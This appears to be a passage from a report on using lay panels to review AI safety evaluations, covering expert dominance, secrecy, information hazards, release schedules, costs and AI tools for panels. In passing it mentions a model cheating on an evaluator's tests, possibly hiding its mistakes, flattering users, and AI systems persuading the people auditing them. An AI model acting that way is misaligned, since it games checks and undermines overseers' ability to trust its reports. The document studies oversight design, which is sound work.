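Another sign of expert dominance is that lay members' scores move further than specialists' after discussion. If a lay member gives an evaluation 7 out of 9, a specialist gives it 3, and both finish on 4, the lay member has moved three points and the specialist one. Specialists also influence each other's scores, so these shifts need to be compared with a baseline. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* found that the average score changed after discussion for 96 per cent of applications reviewed at NIH. Most changes were modest, however, and 80 per cent of final scores fell within the range that the assigned reviewers had set beforehand.

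A panel's secretary could also log each lay question and whether anyone answered it. Suppose a lay member asks whether METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol would change if cheating counted as success, and a specialist explains how METR detects cheating. The minutes might record this as a question and an answer, even though the specialist answered a different question.

Finally, someone could compare lay members' objections with what appears in the report. If "the trial was too small to support this claim" becomes "larger trials would be valuable", specialists who didn't rebut the objection in the meeting may have weakened it during drafting. None of these signs is conclusive, since a lay member's objection may disappear because it was wrong.

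### Breast cancer survivors and patients on funding panels

In the mid-1990s, the US Defense Department put breast cancer survivors on the panels that scored its breast cancer research proposals. Each survivor needed a nomination from a breast cancer organisation. The proposals were scientifically detailed, and most of the research the programme funded in 1998 was laboratory work.

CDMRP's *Consumer Inclusion in Breast Cancer Scientific Peer Review Panels*, a poster from the programme that ran the reviews, reports a survey of 202 survivors and 1,182 scientists who filled in questionnaires before and after their panels met between 1995 and 1997. Similar features of a proposal influenced both groups' assessments, in similar proportions, and both groups supported lay involvement more strongly after working together. Only 61 to 67 per cent of members returned both questionnaires each year, so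 the results may leave out people who disliked the experience.

Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues found that breast cancer survivors and scientists mostly voted alike when reviewing research proposals (*Quantitative impact of including consumers in the scientific review of breast cancer research proposals*, 2002). This counts against the fear that lay reviewers would judge science erratically, but it is little evidence of whether scientists dominated them, because survivors who gave way to the scientists would have cast the same votes as survivors who reached the same view independently.

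A clearer sign of lay influence comes from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of health research. In its first funding round, scientists scored the proposals, and then patients and other non-scientists joined a second phase. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* (Shepherd, Frampton and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 13 of the top 25 proposals after the second phase had been in the top 25 after the first.

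The patients may have caused less of the change than it seems, because the study had no comparison group in which only scientists reviewed the proposals again. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line. The 12 new proposals out of 25 can't be compared directly with that figure, because they are a share of the top 25 rather than of all proposals. If 150 proposals had competed, for example, 12 leaving the top 25 and 12 entering it would be 24 changes, or 16 per cent.

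PCORI's scientists and non-scientists also agreed more closely after discussion, and the patients and other non-scientists seemed to score more harshly. In surveys and focus groups, participants raised concerns about the non-scientists' technical expertise and described a perceived "hierarchy" among reviewers, so the closer agreement could reflect learning or pressure. The researchers doubted how far their findings would apply elsewhere.

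PCORI has reduced expert dominance partly by narrowing the lay reviewers' job. *Conceptual and practical foundations of patient engagement in research* explains that scientists must score all five of PCORI's criteria, while other reviewers must score only three. Specialists are less able to intimidate reviewers who don't have to score the most technical points, but in an AI safety evaluation those may be the points that most need checking.

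### Ethics boards and lay judges

Recordings show more than scores do about what happens in meetings. Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 meetings of research ethics boards at large American medical centres for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012). They also interviewed 15 community members (people with no other tie to the institution) and 152 other members and staff.

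Community members were seldom the main reviewer of a proposal and said they were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in the same position. They contributed much more when they were not assigned to a proposal, and in those cases they concentrated on what the consent form told patients. When they were assigned, they paid more attention than other reviewers to confidentiality.

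The community member's assignment may have mattered more to this pattern than domination by experts, since the same experts were present whether or not the member had one. Presenting a whole proposal requires summarising its science, whereas anyone can interrupt to say that a form is confusing. An AI panel could therefore ask a lay member to follow a specific claim in the system card through the meeting, rather than present the whole evaluation.

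Lay members' accounts differ from board to board. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that the 28 non-scientists on NIH's boards felt listened to, and contrasts them with members at academic medical centres who felt badly prepared and not respected. Klitzman (2012), in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members, and found that non-scientists often felt unable to contribute and that boards varied in how much they encouraged them. This variation suggests that domination depends on how a board operates as well as on the gap in knowledge.

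Courts in several European countries have lay judges who deliberate and vote with professionals. In *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (1972), Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel estimated that lay judges changed the verdict in only about 1 per cent of cases and the sentence in about 6 per cent. In many of these courts, two lay judges sat with one professional and could outvote him. In most cases all the judges agreed from the start, so the low figures don't show how often lay judges disagreed with the professional but gave in.

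Sweden offers a better test, because chance decides which lay judges hear a case. Political parties appoint them, and three usually sit with one professional judge. *Politics in the Courtroom* (2019), by Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson, used data from Gothenburg and found that defendants with distinctively Arabic names were more likely to be convicted when a lay judge from the far-right Sweden Democrats was on the panel. Lay members can evidently sway a decision even when a professional sits with them. Here their influence reflected prejudice, so a panel that experts don't dominate may still reach bad conclusions.

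### Witnesses and organisers

On a citizens' panel, no expert is present to intimidate members while they vote. For *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues studied small-group discussions at 21 Deliberative Polls, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss policy and hear experts. Groups did not routinely move towards the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members. This is reassuring about domination among citizens, but it doesn't cover influence from the people who brief them.

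Jennifer Roberts, Ruth Lightbody and colleagues examined experts' influence on lay members in *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (2020), a study of three Scottish citizens' juries on onshore wind farms. They describe how hard it is to keep a witness's role of informing the jury separate from that of arguing a side. An AI panel would face the same problem. If the organisers introduced a former OpenAI engineer as a neutral guide to how models work, members might examine her statements less closely than those of OpenAI's official witness, even though both had learned the subject at the company.

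Organisers can steer a panel through the information they give it, even when no expert is present. In September 2007, the British government consulted roughly 1,000 people about new nuclear power stations at a set of day-long events. Greenpeace complained about the information participants received, and the following year the market research industry's standards board found that the material had created a real risk of leading people towards a particular answer. A recording of the discussions might not have revealed this problem, because participants received the material before they spoke.

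Organisers also control the agenda by choosing the question. The Department of Energy let citizens at Rocky Flats review the plutonium calculation but not the permitted dose. An AI developer could likewise invite a panel to ask whether METR had scored its tasks correctly, but not whether it had chosen the right tasks. The panel might then miss the evaluation's main weakness even if it did its job well.

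### More lay seats

A lay member who disagrees with six specialists has to wonder whether she has misunderstood, but if a second lay member shares her doubt, she has a reason to think the explanation was at fault. The psychologist Solomon Asch demonstrated this effect in the 1950s by asking people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had unanimously given a wrong answer. His subjects went along with the group about a third of the time. When one other person in the group gave the right answer, subjects went along with the majority only about a quarter as often.

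A lay ally may help less against experts on a technical point than an ally helped Asch's subjects, who could see the lines for themselves and faced a majority with no special knowledge. No controlled comparison appears to have varied the number of lay members on an expert panel, but advice to include more than one is common. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* cites World Health Organization guidance that ethics committees should have enough lay members to influence decisions meaningfully. The breast cancer panels paired a newcomer with a survivor who had served before, which gave the newcomer an ally who could also answer questions.

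### Scoring first, and who speaks first

If members write down a score and their reasons before the meeting, others can see whether they later change them to match the most senior person in the room. Members may still give way, but the record preserves the lay view and shows how far it moved. *Exploring the potential role of community engagement* reports that reviewers from the community and industry scored 42 of 53 research proposals online at the University of California, Irvine, in 2016. The Wisconsin Partnership Program's *Reviewer Opportunities* asks community and academic reviewers to submit an initial review, compare comments and scores with the other reviewers, and revise their own if necessary.

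The closest test of this remedy involved experts. Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, report that the Delphi method reduced groupthink and encouraged panels to fund more innovative ideas. In a Delphi process, people usually give their judgements separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Whether this keeps specialists from dominating lay reviewers remains untested.

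Letting lay members speak first should prevent the experts from setting the topics of discussion in their opening remarks. German law applies the same idea to voting, with lay judges voting before the professionals and the presiding judge voting last. But the judges deliberate together before they vote, and Casper and Zeisel found that lay judges had little influence despite the rule.

Lay members may not want to speak first. *Solution-Based Research to Address Disparities in Precision Cancer Health* reports that non-academic reviewers at an Illinois cancer research centre preferred to hear their academic colleagues before speaking, especially about laboratory studies. They concentrated on whether a project fitted the community's priorities, and the centre changed its procedure to suit them. Speaking first about a study one hasn't understood can be humiliating. Lay members could avoid this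 by submitting a written score before the discussion, then hearing a specialist's explanation and asking questions. The score would keep a record of their first thoughts, but this order is untested.

### A second review by the community

The University of Wisconsin's Institute for Clinical and Translational Research (ICTR) excludes experts from the final discussion of research proposals. *External Community Review Committee* (Smith, Kaufman and Dearlove, 2013) describes how a committee of community representatives ranked proposals again after scientists had reviewed them, using different criteria. According to Recio-Saucedo and colleagues, the committee's ranking led to funding for nine projects that would not otherwise have been funded.

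The design is still in use. UW ICTR's *Mentored Health Outcomes Research Pilot Award* (2024), a call for projects starting in 2026, offers assistant professors up to $75,000. At least two specialists score each application on matters such as its methods and sample size, and a scientific group assesses the best ones. Those that pass go to the community group, which scores them from 1 to 9 on how much the project could improve the health of the people involved and on whether it engages them meaningfully. The community group then makes the final funding recommendations. Applicants write a separate summary for lay readers, which must explain why the research matters and not just simplify the scientific abstract.

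Nine changed decisions are better evidence of influence than a survey in which lay members say they felt heard. The scientists can't talk the committee out of its view, because it has its own criteria and reviews proposals after they do. But the committee never sees the proposals that the scientists reject. Its members also come from agencies and organisations around the state, which probably makes them more confident than people chosen by lot.

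*Incorporating community perspective in research funding* describes a similar committee, set up by the National Multiple Sclerosis Society, that reviews applications scientists have already found sound. Neither body does technical review. In an AI version, specialists could check an evaluation's statistics and code, and a lay committee would then decide whether the published conclusion claims more than the specialists confirmed. The committee would see the specialists' full findings, including their disagreements, and the specialists could not edit its verdict. The committee would catch an overstated conclusion but not a scoring error that the specialists had missed.

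A mixed panel can let its lay members meet alone before each vote, where they could admit what they hadn't understood and find out whether others shared their doubts. The University of Utah goes further, with an ethics panel made up of non-scientists from outside the university, according to CARE-Q (2025). But lay people who have all misread a graph could reinforce one another's mistake. There seems to be no study of whether private sessions make lay reviewers more independent or more accurate.

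### Witnesses, chairs and plain language

A lay panel that chooses some of its witnesses gets information that the developer and the organisers don't control. But lay members rarely know whom to ask for and may pick the most famous expert. Organisers could ask the evaluation's critics and defenders each to propose witnesses, and let the panel choose from both lists. Denmark's consensus conferences gave lay panels a say in choosing witnesses, but nobody seems to have compared panels that choose witnesses with panels that don't.

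A chair from outside AI can insist that a witness answer the question and can stop a specialist from talking over a lay member. *Understanding and optimising patient and public involvement in trial oversight* observed the committees that supervise eight clinical trials and shows why this matters. One public member recalled that she was at first too shy to ask about an unfamiliar term, and then too embarrassed once the others had discussed it for a long time. A statistician on another trial suspected that the formal meetings had bewildered a patient representative who struggled to attend regularly.

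At two of the meetings, senior researchers paused to check that the public members had understood, and explained further when needed. This takes very little effort and spares public members from having to admit that they haven't understood. The study was based on observing chairs and researchers, and it did not test whether such pauses changed any decision. In Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect*, the researcher Sengupta says that a board's culture will change only if its scientists respond differently to lay members, and that the chair is usually one of those scientists.

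### Dissent and answers in writing

If lay members have the right to publish a minority report, specialists can't keep an objection out of the record by outvoting it. On a panel reviewing the biology trial, for example, lay members could write, "We do not think this trial supports the word 'modest'", and explain why, so that readers could compare their reasons with the majority's.

Allowing lay members to dissent in print might lead specialists to stop trying to answer them. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington compared 69 mock juries in *Inside the Jury* (1983). Juries that needed only a majority spent less time deliberating than those that had to be unanimous, and members of small minorities spoke less. The experiment involved no experts, so it can only suggest that specialists might behave similarly.

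Requiring specialists to answer lay questions in writing works against expert domination. The lay member can take time over the reply, show it to an independent adviser and point out if it doesn't answer her question. She also doesn't have to challenge a professor face to face. A developer can still send 40 pages of technical prose, so the rule should probably require a short answer first, followed by the supporting detail. Nobody appears to have tested whether written replies to lay reviewers reduce domination.

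### Training and pay

With training, lay members have to take an expert's word less often. At Irvine, training was a one-hour group call, and only three reviewers contacted the trainers with questions afterwards. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues found evidence that training makes reviewers' scores more consistent with one another. But training could do this by teaching everyone to think like the trainer, so consistent scores don't show that experts dominate lay members less. If a developer's staff, or an AI tool they supplied, taught a panel what counts as a good evaluation, the developer would start to dominate the panel before its first hearing.

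Without pay, lay members who lose wages by attending are likely to drop out, leaving the panel to people who are retired or well-off. The Wisconsin Partnership Program pays community and academic reviewers on the same terms, up to $150 for each stage of a review, which also shows both groups that their time is valued equally. It is unknown whether equal pay makes lay members speak more freely. If the developer under review paid them, they would have the same reason to be agreeable as its contractors.

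### Lay members who become insiders

Most of these remedies work better with practice, but with practice lay members also come to share the specialists' assumptions, and then they stop challenging the specialists even when nobody dominates them. A lay member who has reviewed 20 evaluations knows the vocabulary, likes some of the evaluators and no longer asks the questions that once annoyed them.

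Steven Epstein studied AIDS activists and found that those who had taught themselves virology grew apart from those who hadn't. In 1994, members of the Treatment Action Group urged American regulators not to rush the approval of a new drug before a larger trial, although they came from a movement that had demanded faster access to drugs. Other activists were furious. The group may have learned from several disappointing drugs that weak evidence hurts patients, or it may have absorbed the researchers' priorities. We can't tell which from the change of position alone, just as we can't when a lay member changes her score.

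Some lay members are already insiders when they join. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* reports that some have close ties to the university whose board they sit on, or are retired doctors and scientists. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining an ethics board to represent the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist. For 25 of those years, he had also served on such boards as a scientific member. He may be an excellent reviewer, but he can't supply an untrained person's view.

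Fixed terms would limit the drift, but members would leave just as they become useful. The public member who had been too shy to ask about a term in the clinical trial said she was now comfortable. Pairing veterans with newcomers, as the breast cancer panels did, keeps some experience on the panel while bringing in people who still find things odd. It could also expose drift if both groups score each evaluation alone before the meeting. If the veterans' scores move closer to the specialists' every year while the newcomers' don't, the organisers would know to ask the veterans for their reasons.

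## Whether lay review can cope with secrecy, dangerous details and fast releases

A lay panel that can challenge its experts can still fail if the developer withholds the evidence or releases the model before the panel has finished. AI companies have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential, and they release new models every few weeks.

### What a lay panel could see

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything such a team sees. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

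Commercial secrecy is the weaker reason for keeping lay people out. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The parties have discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A lay reviewer, such as a retired bus driver, poses less of a risk because no rival is likely to hire her. She might still reveal something by accident. She might also trade shares on what she learned, such as a failed test shortly before the company's stock market listing, so she would need to accept the same trading ban as the company's staff.

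Secrets that also bear on safety are harder to deal with. A person who knows of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a company's method of training a model to behave well might be both a trade secret and a reason to doubt that the model behaves well outside tests.

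Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. It would probably want at least as much control over what a lay panel published. The panel would probably also see less than METR does. The panel could reasonably ask for the evaluator's plan, the results, a list of tests the evaluator wanted to run but couldn't, and a record of who disagreed.

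A panel could also ask for a log of the developer's redactions, giving the length of each, the reason for it and the conclusion it affects. If a claim about biological risk rested on 30 redacted pages, the panel could report that nobody outside the company and its evaluator had been able to check the claim.

Two or three members might also read the original records at the developer's office. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for professional auditors, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Keeping the group small makes a leak much less likely. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent for a panel of 20 but 3 per cent for a group of three. The other 17 would have to trust what the three told them, and the three would need an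 independent adviser with them so that they didn't rely solely on the developer's staff for explanations.

### Dangerous details

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause or enable harm. Safety evaluations can create such hazards, because a tester who gets a model to write a working cyberattack then has the attack. But reviewers can answer most questions about the quality of a test without seeing the attack itself.

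| Kind of test | What should stay closed | What a lay reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | The model's instructions, and the steps that would stop a novice | Who took part, for how long, the passing standard, the results, and which experts objected |
| Cyberattack | The attack code and any security hole that nobody has fixed | How many systems the model attacked, how well defended they were, and how often it succeeded |
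| Strength of safeguards | The wording that gets past them | How many people tried, how skilled they were, how long they had, and how often they succeeded |
| Hidden misbehaviour | The full set of test conversations, which later models might learn to recognise | A sample to read on site, and how often the model mentioned being tested |

This separation does not always work. Two research teams had altered bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, and in 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers asked them to publish their conclusions without the details of their methods. Other scientists objected that they needed the methods to check the work. The advisers reversed their recommendation in 2012, after reading revised versions of the papers.

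A lay panel would struggle to judge whether a practice task in an AI safety evaluation resembled making a real weapon. Two biologists might call the task realistic while a third said it left out the hardest step. The panel could report the disagreement, but the third biologist couldn't name the step in public without telling an attacker what to work on. The members would have to rely on specialists on this question, and they should say so in their report.

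Evaluators can avoid some of this by designing tests with harmless records, as Hong and colleagues did when they used a non-pathogenic virus. Such tests are easier to check, but evaluators may learn less from them about the danger, because a harmless substitute may be easier or harder to make than a dangerous virus.

### Lay people who already keep secrets

American courts routinely trust randomly selected people with confidential evidence. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, who usually serve for up to 18 months and decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone. A court can punish a juror who knowingly reveals what happened in the proceedings.

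Grand juries are also a warning, because they normally hear only the prosecutor's side. In 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. Many of those cases never needed a grand jury, so the true refusal rate was higher than 11 in 162,000, but still tiny. Part of the reason may be that prosecutors choose their cases well. Even so, a secret panel that heard only from the developer might well approve nearly everything.

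California's civil grand juries are a closer model. Every year each of the state's 58 counties appoints a jury, usually of 19 residents, to examine local government. The jurors swear an oath of secrecy, read records and interview officials in private, then publish a report. The officials they criticise must reply to the findings, generally within 60 or 90 days. A state could likewise require AI developers to reply to lay reviewers' findings.

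Jurors in US espionage trials can see classified evidence without a security clearance. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary if the summary leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. The judge can read the original and works for neither side. A lay panel reviewing AI safety evaluations would need someone similar, perhaps an independent adviser, to check summaries against the originals, so that the developer doesn't decide alone how to summarise the evidence against it.

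These precedents differ from AI review in two ways. Courts and grand juries can compel people to hand over documents, whereas a lay panel without legal powers would depend on the developer's consent. A leak can also do much more harm. A grand juror who talks may ruin a prosecution or a reputation, but if a panel member leaks a way to make a weapon, punishing him won't make it secret again. The court precedents therefore support showing lay people trade secrets and unflattering test results, but not working methods of attack.

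### Six weeks against seven

The People's Panel on AI, which asked its members for recommendations on AI policy, went from design to delivery in six weeks (Connected by Data, 2024). The facilitator, whose firm ran the discussions, found this schedule very different from those of the firm's other projects and said she was concerned that it would not allow proper deliberation.

Leading AI models don't stay ahead much longer than that. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models, for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for as long. According to Epoch figures in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

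If organisers had started designing a People's Panel on the day a typical leading model came out, the panel would have reported with one week of the model's seven-week lead remaining. The report could still be useful after that, because people go on using a model after a better one appears. The length of the lead is therefore a better measure of what a company gives up by waiting than of how long a review stays relevant.

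Releases can come even closer together. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.7, and released Claude Fable 5 just 12 days later.

### Three ways to fit the calendar

A panel could review each evaluation before release, which would delay the model by three weeks, or 43 per cent of the median lead. This assumes that the developer gives outside evaluators the 20 business days recommended in the AEF-1 standard, and that the organisers recruit and train the panel during that time. The parties would then take a week to redact the evidence and write the briefing, the panel would take a week to hold its hearing and deliberate, and the report and the developer's reply would take another week.

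A company that accepted this delay alone would give its rivals an advantage, so review before release probably requires a law that binds them all. A better objection than lost revenue is that evaluators could use the extra time themselves. They often get only 10 to 14 days before a release. If a company is willing to wait another three weeks, letting evaluators run the tests they had to skip would probably do more for safety than a lay review of a rushed evaluation.

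A standing panel would avoid most of the delay. Twenty-four people might train once and serve for 18 months, as federal grand jurors do. Many of the questions they could usefully discuss, such as how to score cheating or what result would count as a failure, don't depend on a particular model. They could question METR about its plan months before a release. Even within a ten-day testing window, five members could then spend two days on the results, checking whether the evaluator had followed the plan and whether its conclusion was overstated.

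The workload looks manageable. Epoch AI lists nine releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, leaving out smaller and "Pro" versions, or about one a fortnight. If five members spent two days on each release, the total would be 90 person-days, or less than four days for each of the panel's 24 members over 19 weeks. However, five people represent the public less well than 24, and members of a standing panel have time to pick up the evaluators' assumptions. A plan also can't cover every surprise, such as how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

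The third design is a full panel after release or after an incident. It would take six weeks to set up and four to hear witnesses and report, so it would finish in week ten, three weeks after a typical leader had lost its place. Its findings could still improve the next evaluation, because evaluators reuse many tests and scoring rules from one model to the next. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could also add safeguards. If the developer had published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, a finding of danger would come too late, because nobody could recall the copies.

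Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust a model and the software around it. A panel reporting in week ten would have to name the version it had reviewed, and the developer would have to say which criticisms still applied. Brundage and colleagues also want new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh audits. Incidents suit a lay panel better than releases do, because nobody is waiting to launch a product and the panel can compare the evaluation's predictions with what the system did. But OpenAI might be reluctant to open its records on the Hugging Face attack if it expected lawsuits.

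Given this release schedule, a standing panel seems best for routine releases and a larger, temporary panel for incidents. Having a full panel review a model before release might still be worth the delay in rare cases, such as the first time a developer wants to release a model above one of its highest risk thresholds.

### What a panel costs

Climate Assembly UK brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020 and cost about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members and a longer programme, and cost more than €5 million, or at least €33,000 per member. A 20-person panel would cost about £96,000 at the British rate, but the true figure would probably be higher, because a small panel still needs organisers, a facilitator and an adviser, and an AI panel would also need secure premises.

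Evaluators seldom publish what a safety evaluation costs. Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues reported in 2025 that they had spent about $40,000, excluding salaries, on 21,730 automated runs testing nine models on general abilities such as coding and web browsing. A lay panel would cost more than automated tests like these, but probably less than the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

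Nine releases in 19 weeks come to about 25 a year. Convening a new panel of 20 people for each release would cost around £2.4 million a year (roughly $3 million), nearly a third of the annual budget of the American government's testing institute. That is a strong reason not to ask the institute to pay, and another reason to prefer a standing panel. But the companies under review are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars and could afford it, so the cost is not much of an argument against lay review in general.

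### AI tools for the panel

Organisers might save time and money by having AI systems prepare evidence or help run discussions. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that strengthen people's own abilities from tools that replace them. A tool can help members reason by turning a dense information pack into a podcast, or by pointing out a strong objection that the group has ignored as it moves towards consensus. A system that weighs the competing views for members replaces their reasoning. Some organisers also give a model the transcript and hand its summary back to the group as "what you said", which practitioners compare to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions.

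A tool might help by listing each conclusion in a system card next to the evidence offered for it and marking the conclusions that have none. The members would still judge whether the evidence was good enough.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, are more enthusiastic, arguing that AI can summarise and moderate discussions among tens of thousands of people at little extra cost per person. A panel of 20 has less need of this, and the risks that Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge are serious for a review. Models' summaries often give minority views too little space, and in a safety evaluation the minority may be the one evaluator who found the fault. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so two members who disagree about whether a trial is big enough may each be told they are right.

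Enríquez and colleagues also accept that deliberation is slow by nature. They want AI to make information easier to access without rushing people's judgement. In a release schedule, AI might cut the week of preparation to a day or two, but the hearing would take just as long.

The panel also has to consider who made the tool. Hélène Landemore's article in Noema proposes consulting the public through the AI companies' own chatbots, because only they can reach enough people fast enough. She expects this to produce a draft statement of what people want from AI within months, which slower human assemblies would then correct. She concedes that if a single model produced the draft, all its justifications would come from an interested party, the company that built the model. Running a debate between several models would leave a record of where their answers differ, though a few companies would still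 control the models.

This problem is much worse for technical review. If GPT-5.6 Sol briefed a panel on whether the model hides its mistakes, the fault under investigation could distort the briefing. Another OpenAI model might share the fault, and OpenAI would have the same interest in the verdict. If a competitor's model gave the briefing, the competitor would have the opposite interest. The organisers could run a model with public weights on their own computers so that the companies couldn't change it during the review, but the model could still make errors.

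Someone therefore has to compare the briefing with the original documents. If a briefing makes 100 claims and five are wrong, a specialist who checks 20 at random has about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one error. She would do better to check every claim that might change the verdict.

Persuasion is a further risk. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems persuade people better than expert humans do. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI system. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, raised agreement by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times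 as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against AI. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods, and their sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

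Unlike a panel, these participants were alone, heard only one side, and were discussing policy with a system instructed to persuade them. The debate experiments with AI suggest that people judge better when a second system argues against the first. But Hackenburg and colleagues include "the humans tasked with auditing them" among the people whom AI systems with harmful goals might try to influence, and a lay panel would be in that position whenever it questioned the model under review.

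Organisers could limit an AI tool to short answers, require it to cite the test records for each claim and forbid it from recommending a verdict. The effect also weakens with time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift AI produced had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift humans produced was no longer detectable. A panel formed for one release has to vote while any such influence is fresh, but a standing panel could vote again on the same evaluation months later, without the tool, and publish any change.
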